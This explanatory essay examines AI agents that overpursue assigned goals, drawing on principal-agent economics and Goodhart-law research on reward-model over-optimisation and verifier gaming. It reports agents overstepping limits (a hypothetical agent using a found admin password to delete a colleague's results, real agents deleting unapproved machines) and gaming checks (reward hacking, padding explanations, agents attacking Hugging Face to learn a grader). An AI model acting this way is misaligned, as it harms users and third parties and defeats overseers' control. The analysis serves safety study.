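# When AI agents pursue assigned goals too far, and what this means for monitoring them

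## What it means to pursue an assigned goal too far

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. Agents sometimes do damage even when they succeed at a task, either by optimizing a metric past the point where it helps anyone or by using means that nobody allowed. *Overpursuit* means pursuing an assigned goal further than the person who assigned it intended, or by means they did not intend.

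In a hypothetical case, a university research group shares a server whose ten-terabyte disk is full, and its overnight simulations have started crashing because they cannot write their output. The group's administrator asks a coding agent to "free up some disk space on the shared server." The simulations need about 500 gigabytes a night, which the administrator knows but does not think to mention.

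The agent can free too little space. It might empty one temporary folder, recover three gigabytes and report success, or it might ask permission for every deletion until the administrator gives up and does the work by hand. It can also do what the administrator meant. It then deletes the leftovers of finished jobs and some software that can be downloaded again, which frees 600 gigabytes, and reports that another two terabytes are in folders whose owners the administrator may want to ask.

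An agent can pursue a goal too far through *over-optimisation*, which means raising a measurable stand-in past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Suppose an agent asked to free disk space on a group's server tries to free as many gigabytes as possible. After freeing 600, it deletes logs that would explain the server's crashes, then intermediate results that take three days to recompute, then old backups. Its account has permission to delete all of these. By the time it has freed four terabytes, the server is less useful to the group than it was at 600 gigabytes.

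Suppose instead that the agent aims to free a sensible 600 gigabytes, but deleting the temporary files frees only 200. The rest must come from folders that the agent's account cannot change. The agent finds the administrator's password in an old script, logs in with it, and deletes a colleague's folder of results that nobody has opened for a year. This is *overreach*, which means pursuing the assigned task through actions the principal did not authorise. Some papers call it overeagerness.

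An agent can also overreach when it meets no obstacles. After freeing the 600 gigabytes by proper means, it might schedule a weekly deletion of everything older than thirty days and set a storage quota for each member of the group so that the disk doesn't fill up again. These may be good ideas, but the administrator gave permission only for the clean-up.

### The terms, applied to the server

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, in this case the administrator. The *agent* here is the AI model with its command line. The *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. Here the proxy is free gigabytes, and the administrator wants a server the group can work on.

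*Scope* is the set of actions the principal has authorised, openly or by implication. Most of it is implied. The request does not mention passwords or quotas, and an administrator who had to list everything off limits might as well do the job alone. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put this into a formula. Let A be the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Then an operation is overeager when

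operation ∉ A, and the operation either changes something on the system or reads from a sensitive location.

The researchers decide in advance which locations count as sensitive, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. The formula excludes intentions that the agent never acts on, so an agent that considers using the password and then decides against it does not count as overreaching.

Their example is similar to the disk-space case. Someone asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files: two project files, two trash files, and an old backup containing the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. The coding agent Claude Code deleted all five, and the automatic check for task completion recorded a success because the trash was gone.

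Over-optimisation is arguably also a breach of scope, since no reasonable administrator implicitly authorises the deletion of backups. The boundary is blurry, but the two problems call for different remedies. A list of forbidden actions can stop an agent from borrowing a password, but it does much less to stop one from deleting ten thousand files when any single file could be lost without harm but some of them had to be kept.

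The *trajectory* is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results in one run. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools and controls which actions need approval. A harness that required the administrator's approval for every deletion would have saved the colleague's folder, but it would also have interrupted the administrator very often. *Monitoring* means observing an agent's conduct to detect, stop or correct unwanted actions. The administrator could read the command log the next morning, or could have a second AI model read the trajectory during the run and halt the run if needed.

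The remaining factor is *objective strength*, which is how much an agent gives up or risks for one more unit of its goal. Suppose two agents are deciding whether to delete the same old folder, and both put the chance that someone still needs it at one in a hundred. The agent with the weaker objective leaves the folder alone even if deleting it would free 50 gigabytes, while the agent with the stronger objective deletes it to free one gigabyte. They have the same skill and information, and differ only in how much risk they accept per gigabyte. The counterpart for employees in economics is incentive intensity, which is roughly how steeply pay rises with results.

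Nobody can measure this rate directly in a language model, so the evidence comes from behaviour, such as how long an agent persists when something blocks it. OpenAI reported in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the testing report published with the model, that the model took seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. The company suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause, and it saw stronger effects when the standing instructions stressed persistence.

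### Other ways to lose the same folder

When the colleague finds the results gone, overreach is only one possible explanation.

The agent may simply have made a mistake. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was cleaning up a test copy when it followed folder links into a developer's live files and deleted some 48,000 of them. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a script reused a variable name and wiped the wrong folder. A useful test is whether the agent would have run the command if it had known what the command would do. In these cases, it almost certainly would not have. More skill prevents this sort of accident, but it only makes an agent that pursues its goal too far better at doing so, for example by finding a password.

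Real cases can involve both confusion and overreach. OpenAI reports that a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers). When the agent couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. The agent later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines may have been lost. It was confused about the names, but that alone does not explain why it went ahead without asking.

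A planted instruction could also cause the deletion. An outsider might leave a text file on the server stating that the results folder is obsolete and that routine maintenance should remove it, and the agent might believe the file. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests for such attacks, has a category for passing off deletion as normal maintenance. In this case the agent is carrying out an attacker's wish, and training it to distrust text it finds in files would help. That training would not help an agent that misjudges its scope without being deceived. Researchers do not always keep the two problems apart. Qu and colleagues call such attacks a separate problem, yet they list complying with planted instructions among typical overeager behaviours.

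Reward hacking is harder to separate from overpursuit because the two overlap. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. This can happen because the score itself is flawed, or because a gap in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge even though the score is reasonable. On the server, the agent might edit the script that reports free space, or move the colleague's folder to a second disk that the report does not cover and that the group wipes every week. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of server repairs, counts it as reward hacking when an agent deliberately substitutes a temporary recovery for a lasting fix to pass the checks.

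Overreach and reward hacking overlap when an agent over-optimises. An agent that deletes backups to raise the count of free gigabytes is exploiting a flawed score, so both terms apply. Overreach with the borrowed password is different because the agent gets real space and the simulations run. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test suite, defines a reward hacker as an agent that scores well without fulfilling the intended objective, so this case would not qualify. Overreach can fulfil the objective completely while causing harm elsewhere.

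In a single run, agents can both game a measure and attack an uninvolved company to do it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a security test worked out the correct answers without performing the break-ins that the test required. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was unconnected to the task, to learn how the grader worked and make the answers look legitimate.

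Experts emphasise different aspects of such incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an August 2026 article about a British security test in which agents acted against outsiders, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the behaviour to the old problem of reward hacks. In her account, people asked a system to hack and it did. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research group Apollo Research, stresses that agents repeatedly took unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Mitchell is right that people set the task and made the behaviour possible. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, which a badly posed task does not explain.

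The last explanation is scheming, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes as agents pursuing covert goals. A scheming agent might use clean-up as a pretext to delete the folder because it holds test results that would lead the group to switch to another model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes a scheming model, which works towards goals that diverge from the user's, from an overeager one, which takes surprising and sometimes reckless actions for the user's own goals. The paper's tests give an agent small opportunities to be overeager, such as finding a colleague's valid login in a nearby file just after its own has failed.

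Developers' records so far point to overpursuit. OpenAI rates unwanted actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol reach it. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise reports workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, all aimed at completing the user's task.

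These are companies judging their own products, and a model's motive is hard to determine. Anthropic first said that its models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later weakened this claim after concluding that the models' reasoning tended to favour whatever let them continue. Asking a model about its motive afterwards reveals little. Breunig (2026), a writer on AI who works with such agents, points out in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model will almost always apologise when a user confronts it, even for a good decision. Breunig adds that unrequested changes look like initiative to a user who agrees with them and like ineptitude or sabotage to one who does not. Concealment does not establish motive either, because an agent intent on finishing its task may hide a step that would get it stopped.

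### Shirking and its reverse

The familiar worry about people who work for others is that they will do too little. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the standard explanation. The agent has to make the effort, but the principal gets the reward and cannot see the effort directly. It is therefore rational for the agent to cut corners, as it is for a student in a group project with a shared grade. Employers respond by supervising employees or by offering commissions and bonuses that make the effort worthwhile.

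Little of this applies to the agent on the server. It has no personal time to protect, and the principal pays for its computing time. Users also complain when agents check in too often, Breunig notes, so companies build models that make assumptions and keep working. Bonuses don't carry over to AI agents either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, observes that performance pay works only on an agent with some self-interest, and that giving an AI system self-interest would create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency tries to solve.

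The same study holds that the trouble with AI agents is often a lack of competence rather than of motivation. That was a reasonable view in January 2025, but it fits less well with newer evidence that agents can be too motivated to get a result. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness to complete the task and a tendency to treat whatever the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed.

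AI agents also sometimes do too little. *Teaming Up with AI* mentions systems that hide their abilities to avoid pursuing a user's goal, and the agent that frees three gigabytes and reports success is shirking in the ordinary way. The usual remedy for shirking is a stronger incentive, but that would make the problem worse in an agent that already goes too far.

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, identifies a problem common to economics and AI alignment, which is how to get agents to try to do what we want. The agent with the borrowed password was trying very hard. Economic theory has a rule of thumb that employees with strong incentives should also be closely monitored. The rule seems to extend naturally to AI agents, since an agent that will risk more to free another gigabyte has more reason to look for a password. But employers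 who monitor output are looking for shortfalls. An administrator who checks only the amount of free space will catch an agent that stopped at three gigabytes but approve of one that deleted the backups.

The questions are whether an agent with a stronger drive towards its goal needs more monitoring, and whether that monitoring should cover the result, the commands and the reasoning behind them, or each risky step before the agent takes it.

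## Why optimising a proxy harder can make results worse

An agent that frees disk space by deleting files is doing useful work up to 600 gigabytes but causing damage by four terabytes, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. A later and better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

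Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four routes, which often operate together:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The applicant with the best test result out of a thousand is probably able, and probably also had a good day.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not far outside it. A paragraph is often a better answer than a single line, but forty pages are not better still.
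- *Causal*: somebody changes the proxy without touching whatever connected it to the goal. A teacher who raises the marks in the register has taught nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: another party with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The regressional route is unavoidable, since no proxy is exact, but it is fairly harmless. Suppose that a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and that quality and noise have equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so more optimisation still helps. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two worse cases. Under its weak Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further is useless for the goal,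 and under its strong law, doing so is harmful. Over-optimisation is the strong case, and it is not obvious why it happens.

### Measuring the turn

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first extensive measurements of the effect in language models. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the standard way to train chatbots. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then optimise the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people like.

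Finding out when the proxy stops tracking people's preferences would require asking people repeatedly, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while recording the gold model's scores for the language model's answers.

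The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the researchers select the one with the highest proxy score. This does not change the language model. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the language model step by step so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

Both methods shift the distribution of answers away from what the original model would have produced. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the size of this shift. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after optimisation. Then

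KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. If optimisation changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the KL is 0. If a model used to answer yes or no with equal probability and now always answers yes, the KL is log 2, or about 0.69. The KL becomes large when the optimised model favours answers that the original model would hardly ever have given.

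For best-of-n sampling, the KL depends only on n. Rank all the answers the original model might give by their proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u, whereas the winner among n answers has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners. Since log u averages −1/n among winners, this comes to

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

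Gao and colleagues worked with the square root, d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They set the original model's gold score to zero and looked for formulas that fitted the gold score R as d increased. The best fits were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, α reflects how much the first steps of optimisation improve true quality, and β reflects how strongly it then declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal route, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

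The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd and the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d, so the slope is α − β log d − β. That is zero when log d = (α/β) − 1, so the peak is at d = exp((α/β) − 1).

Invented constants show what the best-of-n formula implies. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak lies at d = 2:

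| d | KL | Samples per question (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this made-up case, picking the best of 22,000 answers gives a result no better than picking the best of six. The proxy score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who looks only at the proxy sees steady progress.

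Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, so it cannot hold there. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, which makes KL a poor way to compare the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

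### What moves the peak, and when to stop

As the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher and began to decline later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data improved the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

When the researchers optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, even though a more capable model could plausibly find the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger model started out better and gained less. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers compared just two sizes and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. The OpenAI agents that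 attacked Hugging Face to learn how a grader worked are closer to that case.

Developers often try to limit over-optimisation with a *KL penalty*. Training then maximises the proxy reward minus λ × KL, where KL measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour and the developer chooses λ. A lower λ lets the model move further for each extra unit of reward, so a low λ is the nearest thing in training to a strong objective. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not improve it at any given KL. The penalty's effect resembled *early stopping*, which means ending the optimisation before the true objective starts to fall. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

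Early stopping is cheap and does not require a better proxy. Its difficulty is that somebody has to know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could read it off the gold curve, which developers outside such an experiment don't have. A developer can instead pay for an occasional measurement of true quality, for example from human raters, and stop when that starts to drop. For best-of-n, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove when this is safe. If true quality first rises and then falls as one moves up the proxy's ranking, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak, and the first real drop is the right place to stop. (Designs called quantilizers limit optimisation differently, by choosing at random among good options.)

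Collecting fresh labels during training can move the peak. Suppose developers split the optimisation into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new human judgements at each stage. This would raise the final gold score by βd log k under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, provided α and β stay the same between stages. They derived this result but did not test it.

Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the language model directly on people's choices between answers, so there is no separate reward model to over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It estimated true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a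 person.

They found the same hump. Runs with loose limits on KL often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better. Penalising long summaries did not fix the problem, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for length. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the results are better evidence for the hump than for the exact formula. The usual training statistics, such as how accurately the model predicted people's choices, had little relation to the quality of the summaries, so a developer could not have used them to find the peak.

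Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data, the question that Gao and colleagues had left open. In their simplified model, true quality is normally distributed across answers with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, of which roughly a fraction p is relevant to a given question, and a KL budget of K, the gain in true quality is at most about

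σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. While K is below log(pM), further optimisation can improve the result. Above that level, the data cannot support more improvement, and optimising further risks over-optimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, it can rise by about 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling means drawing about ten times as many samples. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 40%.

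The experiments support the formula fairly well. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and measured how the best achievable gold score grew between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Growth with √log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, though for the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted almost as well. The formula is an upper limit that levels off, so it indicates where further optimisation stops helping but not how steeply the gold score will then fall.

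All of these curves use a gold model in place of people. That model can at best reproduce the labels people give, so it misses any gap between those labels and what people want, such as when an answer only looks right to the person judging it. Gao and colleagues regarded this as the main limitation of their work. It probably makes their curves optimistic, because real proxies have both this error and the error of imperfectly predicting the labels.

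### Why the top scores can be the wrong ones

Best-of-n sampling uses only the top of the proxy's ranking. With 64 samples, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, as Gui and colleagues point out. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still misjudge the high-scoring responses that get selected. Whether the true objective keeps rising, levels off or falls as the number of samples grows depends on the proxy's largest errors.

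A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare, as with losses in financial crashes. Human heights are light-tailed, since nobody is four metres tall. If a proxy's errors are light-tailed, an exceptional score probably belongs to a good answer with a moderate error in its favour. If they are heavy-tailed, an exceptional score probably comes from an exceptional error and is almost no evidence of the answer's quality.

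Gui and colleagues worked out how best-of-n behaves when true quality is bounded and the proxy's errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, more samples keep improving true quality. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, the improvement levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the selected answer's true quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer.

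The KL penalty can also fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can then earn an enormous proxy reward while barely moving from its original behaviour and getting no better at the real task. Suppose, for example, that a model changes only one answer per thousand, replacing it with one that the proxy overrates by more than 1,000 points. Its average score rises by at least about one point. If the original model's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If the chance is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is about 1, because the original model is far less likely to produce such errors. As the errors become rarer and proportionally larger, the divergence approaches zero in the first case but not in the second.

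Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They had also proved that independent, light-tailed errors do no lasting harm, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. The most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the answer's quality. Gui and colleagues show how this could work. If a proxy scores good answers consistently but bad answers erratically, the highest scores will go to bad answers that happened to get a large error in their favour. Even normally distributed noise can then make the selected answer worse than a random one.

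The theoretical paper *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad family of reward tails. Best-of-n cannot reach an enormous proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, because the score can grow only slowly with the number of samples. The true quality of the selected answer can still fall back to average as the number of samples grows, so the paper is compatible with the results it seems to contradict.

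Gui and colleagues checked for these effects in 65 combinations of task and real reward model, with 32 answers per question and a reliable way to mark each answer. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the answers that the reward model ranked in the top eighth were worse than average. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of the six, which used the reward model Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at two samples and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 32. In three others, selecting by score made results worse from the second sample onwards. With Starling-7B, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points.

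So over-optimisation by selection looks uncommon at these budgets. It could still be common at larger budgets, because a flaw confined to the top thousandth of answers rarely shows up until someone draws about a thousand samples. The concentration in code is also a concern because much of agents' work is programming.

### When a program checks the answer

Developers now train many agents on outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the checking program is the *verifier*. Verifiers are imperfect because tests cover only some cases and a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, which leaves gaps that an agent can exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing views of how a verifier's errors affect training. One is that training is robust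 to them and any cheating comes from the original model, and the other is that training amplifies the cheating.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, provide the clearest case of over-optimisation in this setting, because they could compute the true objective exactly. Their models had to explain why an access gate allowed or blocked a request. The gate's decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, which makes 124,416 possible cases. That is few enough for a program to work out exactly which features mattered in each decision. The true reward measures whether an explanation cites those features.

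The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on deliberately flawed verifiers. One of them rewarded an explanation if the cited features were enough to determine the decision. An explanation with unnecessary features added still passes this test, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average, so the model had room to improve. Training on the flawed verifier also made results worse in all ten replication runs, clearly so in seven, though by varying amounts.

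Other flaws had milder effects. A verifier that checked only for the words "allow" or "block" soon gave nearly every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps and its true score barely moved. Random errors weakened the training signal, and an AI judge did no measurable harm. Verifiers were dangerous when they systematically overrated something the model could easily do more of.

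Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports a case in which optimising a flawed proxy did little harm. The study trained small coding models on the same tasks with two sets of tests. One was a widely used set that averaged about three tests per task and let some wrong programs through. The other had about a hundred tests per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8 percentage points, and in the main model, about half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Yet on new problems, that model scored only 0.2 points lower after training on the weak tests than after training on the strong ones. The models already made the same mistakes before training, and training did not make those mistakes more frequent.

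These findings conflict less than they seem to. Padding is a single trick that increases reward on every question, so training can find and reinforce it. The bugs in Zhang's study were specific to particular tasks, so learning one did not help a model earn more reward on others. Zhang also trained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

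Evidence from larger systems suggests exploitation, but less clearly. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles in which they had to infer a rule, such as "trains with red cars go east". Models trained on verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the answer for each train without finding the rule, and the verifier accepted these lists. Models without such training, including GPT-4.5, did not. These are finished products that differ in other ways too, so the training may not explain the difference. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which scores the proxy and the true objective separately, models that had learned to cheat in one setting also cheated on other programming tasks.

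*SpecBench* (2026) provides the most relevant numbers for agents on long tasks. It contains 30 programming projects, ranging from a small parser to a whole operating-system kernel. Agents could see one set of tests, while a hidden set checked whether the same features worked together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. This gap shows that the visible tests, which serve as the proxy, overstate how well the code works. It is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than the padding experiment because it does not show that the hidden score fell as the agent worked harder.

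A model's score on new problems can also fall because of overfitting, in which the model learns the peculiarities of its training problems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the last version of a model reached a reward of 0.752 in training, while its reward on held-out problems fell to 0.539. The same verifier produced both numbers, so overfitting may explain the fall. Early stopping helps whether the cause is overfitting or a flawed proxy, but a better verifier would not fix overfitting.

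Held-out problems scored with the original verifier can reveal overfitting but not a flaw in the verifier itself, which will accept the same bad answers on new problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and that it can be impossible to tell from the record whether correctness is rising or falling. A developer who wants to stop training when correctness peaks therefore needs information from outside the reward. The paper proposes auditing a sample of answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In small simulated decision problems, this reduced exploitation of the verifier and made more of the answers correct.

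## What happens to what the objective leaves out

A proxy can measure something accurately and still cause harm through what it omits. The count of free gigabytes on the research group's server is exact, but it doesn't account for the backups, the crash logs or a colleague's results.

Economists study this problem as *incomplete contracts*. A complete contract would fix an agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance, which people can hardly ever do in practice. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers can't foresee every circumstance, thinking through the ones they can foresee takes a lot of work, and nobody knows how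 to turn some wishes into a usable reward. Sometimes designers leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to define the right reward for each.

Omitting a goal from an agent's objective does no harm if pursuing the rewarded goal doesn't affect the omitted one. Problems arise when the two goals compete for something scarce.

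### Two tasks and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer can measure output well. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

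In the simplest version of their model, an agent divides attention between a measured task (t₁) and an unmeasured task (t₂). The agent's pay is a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured output. The burden of working depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task but earns money only on the measured one. If α is even slightly above zero, the agent moves all attention to the measured task and works longer, until the pay for another hour only just makes up for the effort. If α is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the principal asks.

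Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to some limit without extra pay, and point out that most earlier models had ignored this. Without this assumption, a flat wage would get no work done in their model. They then consider a builder renovating a house, whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, a flat wage beats any bonus proportional to measured output, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

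Suppose an agent has 10 units of attention to split between two tasks. The principal's value is √t₁ + √t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the attention each task gets, so both tasks matter equally and both have diminishing returns. The agent is rewarded only for the first task, which makes √t₁ the proxy.

| t₁ | t₂ | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
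| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Going from an even split to full attention on the first task raises the proxy by 41% and lowers the value by 29%. Most of that loss comes from the last unit, which raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the value by 0.84. An agent that started with only 1 unit on the rewarded task would first raise the value from 4.00 to 4.47 and then lower it. The over-optimisation curves show the same rise and fall, but here the proxy contains no error.

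A reward can also make people work harder, which might make up for the neglect. In this example, the agent's total attention would have to double to 20 units just to bring the value back to 4.47, and the principal would have to pay for the extra work. A flat wage is therefore best here unless the agent responds very strongly to the bonus.

Tasks often compete only partly. If the principal can measure the first task without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward rate reduces to

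α = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If both efforts are worth 1 and d is one half, the best rate is 0.5, although the principal gains 1 from each unit of measured effort. If d is 1, the best rate is zero. It can even be negative, when the displaced effort is worth more. But if work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the principal should reward the measured task more than its own value would suggest.

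Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to franchisees owning the long-term value of their restaurants, which gives them a reason to protect it, whereas a manager on commission might run the restaurant down. Other explanations are possible, so the example supports their account but doesn't test it.

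In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes what can happen when an employer sets strong incentives. The bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily and kept raising the targets. Some managers then opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. These managers had found an activity that raised their measured sales but was worth almost nothing to the bank, which goes beyond neglecting unmeasured work.

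The case for a flat wage only partly carries over to AI, because a model that gets no reward for a task does whatever its earlier training taught it, which may or may not include dividing its effort as the user would like. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead recommend weaker rewards for what is easy to measure. A self-driving car might need less reward for speed than its designers could give it, because they can't reliably reward courtesy to other drivers. In some cases designers should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

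### When the loss has no limit

The agent on the server deletes backups because they take up the space it has been told to free, not because it is short of attention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models cases like this, where the scarce resource is in the world. A person wants more of each of L features of the world, but a robot's proxy objective covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. Limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything. The robot changes the world step by step and eventually reaches the highest available proxy score, or raises the score without limit if there is no maximum.

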